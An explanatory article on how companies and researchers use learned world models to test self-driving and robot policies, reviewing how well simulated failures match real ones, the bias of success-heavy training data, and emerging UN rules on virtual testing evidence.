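Waymo, Baidu and Wayve describe learned world models as tools for testing self-driving software before it reaches the road. In their public documents, the companies explain what the models can generate but give few figures on how closely simulated failures match real ones. Robotics researchers have published more of these comparisons, because they can run the same policy in a video model and on a physical robot and count the failures in both.

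### Three driving evaluators

Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo claims that this training lets the model simulate situations its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way. Engineers can also rerun a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the simulated floodwater would stop a car as real water would.

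Baidu launched the virtual city Apollo World on 3 November 2026. According to DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a Chinese business column, the other road users are AI agents that react to the tested car, which can complete a whole taxi trip there. Baidu says the system covers about 100,000 virtual kilometres a day, so it would need almost ten years to match the 350 million kilometres that Baidu says its cars have driven autonomously. Its value for rare hazards therefore depends on choosing dangerous situations rather than covering distance. Baidu reproduces risky events from its taxis' real trips and varies the weather and traffic. This should work for hazards the fleet has recorded, if the selection process keeps them. The column lists physical accuracy among Baidu's criteria for a good world model but reports no score for Apollo World.

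Wayve argues for generating hazards because real ones are rare. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles and that 0.064% of those crashes involve a tree. That works out to one tree collision every 836 million miles (1.3 billion kilometres), nearly four times the distance Baidu's fleet has driven. Wayve's latest model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. EVMagz adds that Wayve trained it on about ten times more data.

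According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve also claims that in early studies, tests in GAIA-3 closely mirrored real driving results and that it had to reject only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The drop in rejections is hard to interpret, because the video may have improved or the check may have become more lenient. An accepted test can also still show the wrong outcome.

### The same policies in simulation and reality

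In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team ran eight versions of a robot policy on a two-armed robot and in the video generator Veo 2, which the team had fine-tuned on robot data. People scored each eight-second attempt as a success or failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated how often each one succeeded. The team also tested the best version with new backgrounds, distracting toys nearby, and unfamiliar objects to pick up. The simulator predicted which of these changes would hurt performance most. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

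Other groups have made similar comparisons. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tests surgical robot policies on tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts both the camera images and the robot's joint positions, since many policies need both. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) covers opening and closing drawers, and *DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated outcomes with those of a physics simulator. The table gives each study's results for its own model. A correlation of 1 means that simulated success rates rise in a straight line with the reference rates, but the simulated rates could still all be too high or too low.

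| Evaluator | Reference | Correlation | Error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | Real robot, one policy under different scene changes | 0.86 | Too low |
| Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Real surgical robot, 24 pairs of policy and task | 0.72 | Too high by 14 percentage points on average |
| ProWorld | Real robot, 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 | Too high for weak policies |
| Inertial Video World Models | Separate real trials, four policies | 0.99 (calculated from the published rates) | Too high for the weakest policy, too low for the others |
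| DreamTrue | Physics simulator, 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | 0.94 (ranks only) | Almost none on average |

A high correlation can hide large errors. In the drawer tests, the four policies' real success rates were 0%, 63%, 80% and 87%, but their simulated rates were 14%, 56%, 58% and 69%. The simulation ranked the policies correctly and the correlation is almost perfect, yet a policy that never worked in reality succeeded about one time in seven in simulation. The gap between the two middle policies also shrank from 17 points to less than 3.

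Results also depend on the test conditions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six policies, with 90 sessions each, but its model replayed actions that each policy had already chosen, so the policies never reacted to generated images. This avoids the errors that build up when a policy responds to a slightly wrong image and the model then predicts from that response.

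Independent testing has produced much weaker results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published world models on 20 two-handed tasks, using a conventional simulator as the reference. For each task, it calculated the correlation between the world model's results and the reference results across five policies. The best model averaged 0.60 and the worst −0.31, while repeating the tests in the reference simulator gave 0.94. Part of the difference from the table may come from calculating the correlation separately for each task, which is a stricter test. When a study pools several tasks, a model can score well just by predicting which tasks are hard.

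WorldFailBench also includes the test most relevant to safety. It uses 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate changes sharply, and checks whether world models predict the change. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95%), the models underestimated the change. In one task, a policy always succeeded with a bottle turned to one angle and always failed when it was turned 20 degrees further. Four models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

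These studies mostly concern common failures, such as missed grasps. Zbinden and colleagues ran ten real trials for each policy-task pair. A policy that succeeds in all ten could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, so the correlations contain almost no information about failures that happen once in 10,000 attempts.

### Evaluators trained on success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes failures as "sparse, filtered out, or entirely absent". This filtering is usually by outcome rather than plausibility, but it should distort a model in the same way, by making failed grasps too rare in its predictions.

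Most of the evidence suggests that world models tend to overestimate policies' success. *GigaWorld-1* reports that baseline video models often did so. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, though it used only five real attempts per policy and task. The Veo simulator is an exception, so training on demonstrations does not always lead to overestimates. The DeepMind team reports that its model struggles with contact, especially with small objects, which could make some attempts fail in simulation that would succeed in reality.

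Zbinden and colleagues trained one version of their surgical model on successful episodes only and another on both successes and failures. The success-only version overestimated success by 32.5 points, often by generating impossible rescues, such as a needle that snaps into a misaligned gripper. The version trained with failures overestimated it by 14 points. Adding failures removed more than half of the error but barely improved the ranking of policies. The average ranking error, where 0 is a perfect order, fell only from 0.146 to 0.129. On knot tying, the success-only version correlated better with real results.

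This comes close to a withholding experiment, but the version with failures also had more training data, and nobody trained a control version on the same number of extra successes. Extra successes seem unlikely to have corrected a bias towards success, though, so the failures probably caused most of the improvement.

*ProWorld* reports a similar pattern. Its fitted line for simulated success, *y*, against real success, *x*, was *y* = 0.76*x* + 18.4 without simulated failures in the training data and *y* = 0.82*x* + 10.5 with them (both in per cent). Adding the failures therefore lowered the simulated rate from 26% to 19% for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, but only from 79% to 76% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. The correlation rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95. The simulator data that supplied the failures made up only about 1% of the pretraining hours, so a small addition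 can evidently help.

Which failures a model is trained on matters as much as how many. In *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers changed the robot's actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening its grip or making it let go early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained existing models further on both the successes and the failures. In tests on a physical robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone predicted something resembling success for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Adding the altered sequences to the training reduced this to 10 of 30.

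With the same number of failures per task, a model learned far more from these altered demonstrations than from fresh failures by a robot policy. The average gap between its scores for successful and failed actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the fresh failures. A likely reason is that each altered attempt starts from the same scene as the original, so the model can connect the different ending to the different action. By analogy, a driving model might learn most from crashes and narrow escapes that begin the same way, and a filter that removes the crashes but keeps the escapes would break up these pairs.

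Adding failures can also make a model too pessimistic. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues cut the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of real successes that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but this was because it rated nearly everything as a failure, including 99% of successes.

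Further training on successes can instead make a model show fewer failures. *MiraBench* gave models actions altered so that they should fail, and counted how often the generated videos showed the failure. After further training on mostly successful robot data, the smaller version of the DreamDojo model completed 92% of normal tasks, up from 14%, but showed 23% of the failures, down from 49%. The larger version showed 13% of the failures both before and after. These scores may exaggerate the bias toward success, because the researchers assumed that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues carried out actions altered in the same ways, at a range of strengths, in one set of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded.

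### How a missing hazard changes the ranking

An evaluator can get every failure rate wrong and still rank the safer policy first. For example, if it estimates every policy's failure rate at half the true value, the order stays the same. The ranking may be wrong, however, if the evaluator leaves out a hazard that one policy handles much worse than another.

Suppose policy A fails in 5% of hazards and policy B in 50%. In other situations, A fails 10 times per million runs and B fails 8 times. With *h* hazards per million runs, the total failures per million are

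A = 10 + 0.05*h* and B = 8 + 0.5*h*.

At the true rate of 10 hazards per million runs, A fails 10.5 times and B fails 13 times, so A is safer. If filtering leaves the evaluator with only 2 hazards per million, A appears to fail 10.1 times and B 9 times, so a developer would choose B. The ranking reverses when *h* falls below about 4.4, that is, when filtering removes a little over half of the hazards.

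Checking the evaluator on earlier policies might not reveal that it is missing a hazard. If those policies all handled the hazard about equally well, leaving it out would not have changed their ranking. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

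### Shared blind spots

A world model used as an evaluator is more likely to miss a policy's weaknesses when both learn from the same filtered data, because the evaluator then tends to lack the hazards that the policy has not learned to handle. Suppose the evaluator omits 20% of hazard types and the policy mishandles 20%. If the two gaps are unrelated, about 4% of hazard types fall into both, and tests can reveal the other 16% or so that the policy mishandles. If the same filter caused both gaps, they could overlap completely, and tests would then reveal none of the policy's weaknesses.

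Wang and colleagues list shared data and shared internal representations as a cause of simultaneous failure. Training and evaluation already overlap in some systems. Zbinden and colleagues trained their surgical policies on the same dataset that they used to fine-tune the evaluator. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulation as a tool for both training and testing its driving system, and Baidu also uses Apollo World for both. Sharing is often sensible because good data are expensive, and none of these documents shows that sharing has hidden a hazard. A developer could check for hidden hazards by testing one policy in two evaluators, only one of which shares the policy's training data, and comparing the failures found in each.

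### Possible remedies

Broad pretraining could fill some of the gaps in fleet data. A model trained on films and news footage of floods may generate a flooded street even if no test car has encountered one. But pretraining alone has not been enough in the cases researchers have measured. Vista and GEM both started from a general video generator and still missed most of the 100 dashcam crashes. The surgical model started from NVIDIA's Cosmos, and its success-only version still greatly overestimated success. The DreamDojo result suggests this is partly because later training on successes can weaken what a model has learned about failure.

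The pretraining data may also have gaps. Google filtered Veo's training data for quality and removed unsafe content, which might have included some footage of injuries. Waymo's model started from a newer and more general system than those in these tests, so it may do better. A fair test would give the model the moments before real crashes that appear in neither Waymo's fleet data nor the pretraining videos.

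Engineers can also add a hazard to a scene instead of waiting for the model to produce one. The DeepMind team edited dangerous objects or people into pictures of a robot's workspace. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when it was told to grab a red block quickly. When it was told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with scissors still lying on the laptop. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The evaluator can therefore find real problems, but the team didn't report how many the evaluator missed. To measure that, they would need to start with unsafe behaviour by the real robot and check how often the simulator reproduces it.

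Prescribing hazards can correct the ranking in the example above. An engineer could run both policies in hundreds of prescribed hazards, measure failure rates of 5% and 50%, and take the figure of 10 hazards per million from crash records. The totals would then be 10.5 and 13, as in reality. However, the evaluator must also correctly simulate what happens after a policy fails. If it turned nine out of ten failures in hazards into safe endings, the totals would be 10.05 for A and 8.5 for B, and B would again look safer. Models can get the consequences wrong even when researchers prescribe the scene exactly, as they did in WorldFailBench's bottle test. Engineers can also prescribe only the hazards they think of.

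The third defence is that no developer relies on a world model alone. Waymo's cars, for example, have a separate onboard system that checks each path the driving model proposes. Such a check may catch an error that simulation missed, especially if it doesn't depend on the same training data. Road tests are also independent of the simulator, but they seldom include the rarest hazards. This defence is therefore strong for common errors and weaker for rare ones, where several tests may all be uninformative.

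### Rules on virtual testing

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety.

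Manufacturers may use virtual tests as evidence, but they have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). The proposal for a parallel global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, so a simulator could not replace track or real-world tests (GlobalAutoRegs). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the draft rules relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This leaves much of the judgement about a particular simulator to the manufacturer and the authority that assesses it.

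How well such rules deal with missing hazards will depend on what counts as credible. If a manufacturer has to show only that simulated and real results agree on average, an evaluator that lacks a rare hazard could easily pass. An amendment proposed on 10 June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs would address the problem more directly by requiring manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limitations. For a learned world model, it would be useful to list the types of hazard missing from the training data and report the share of known crash recordings the filters rejected.
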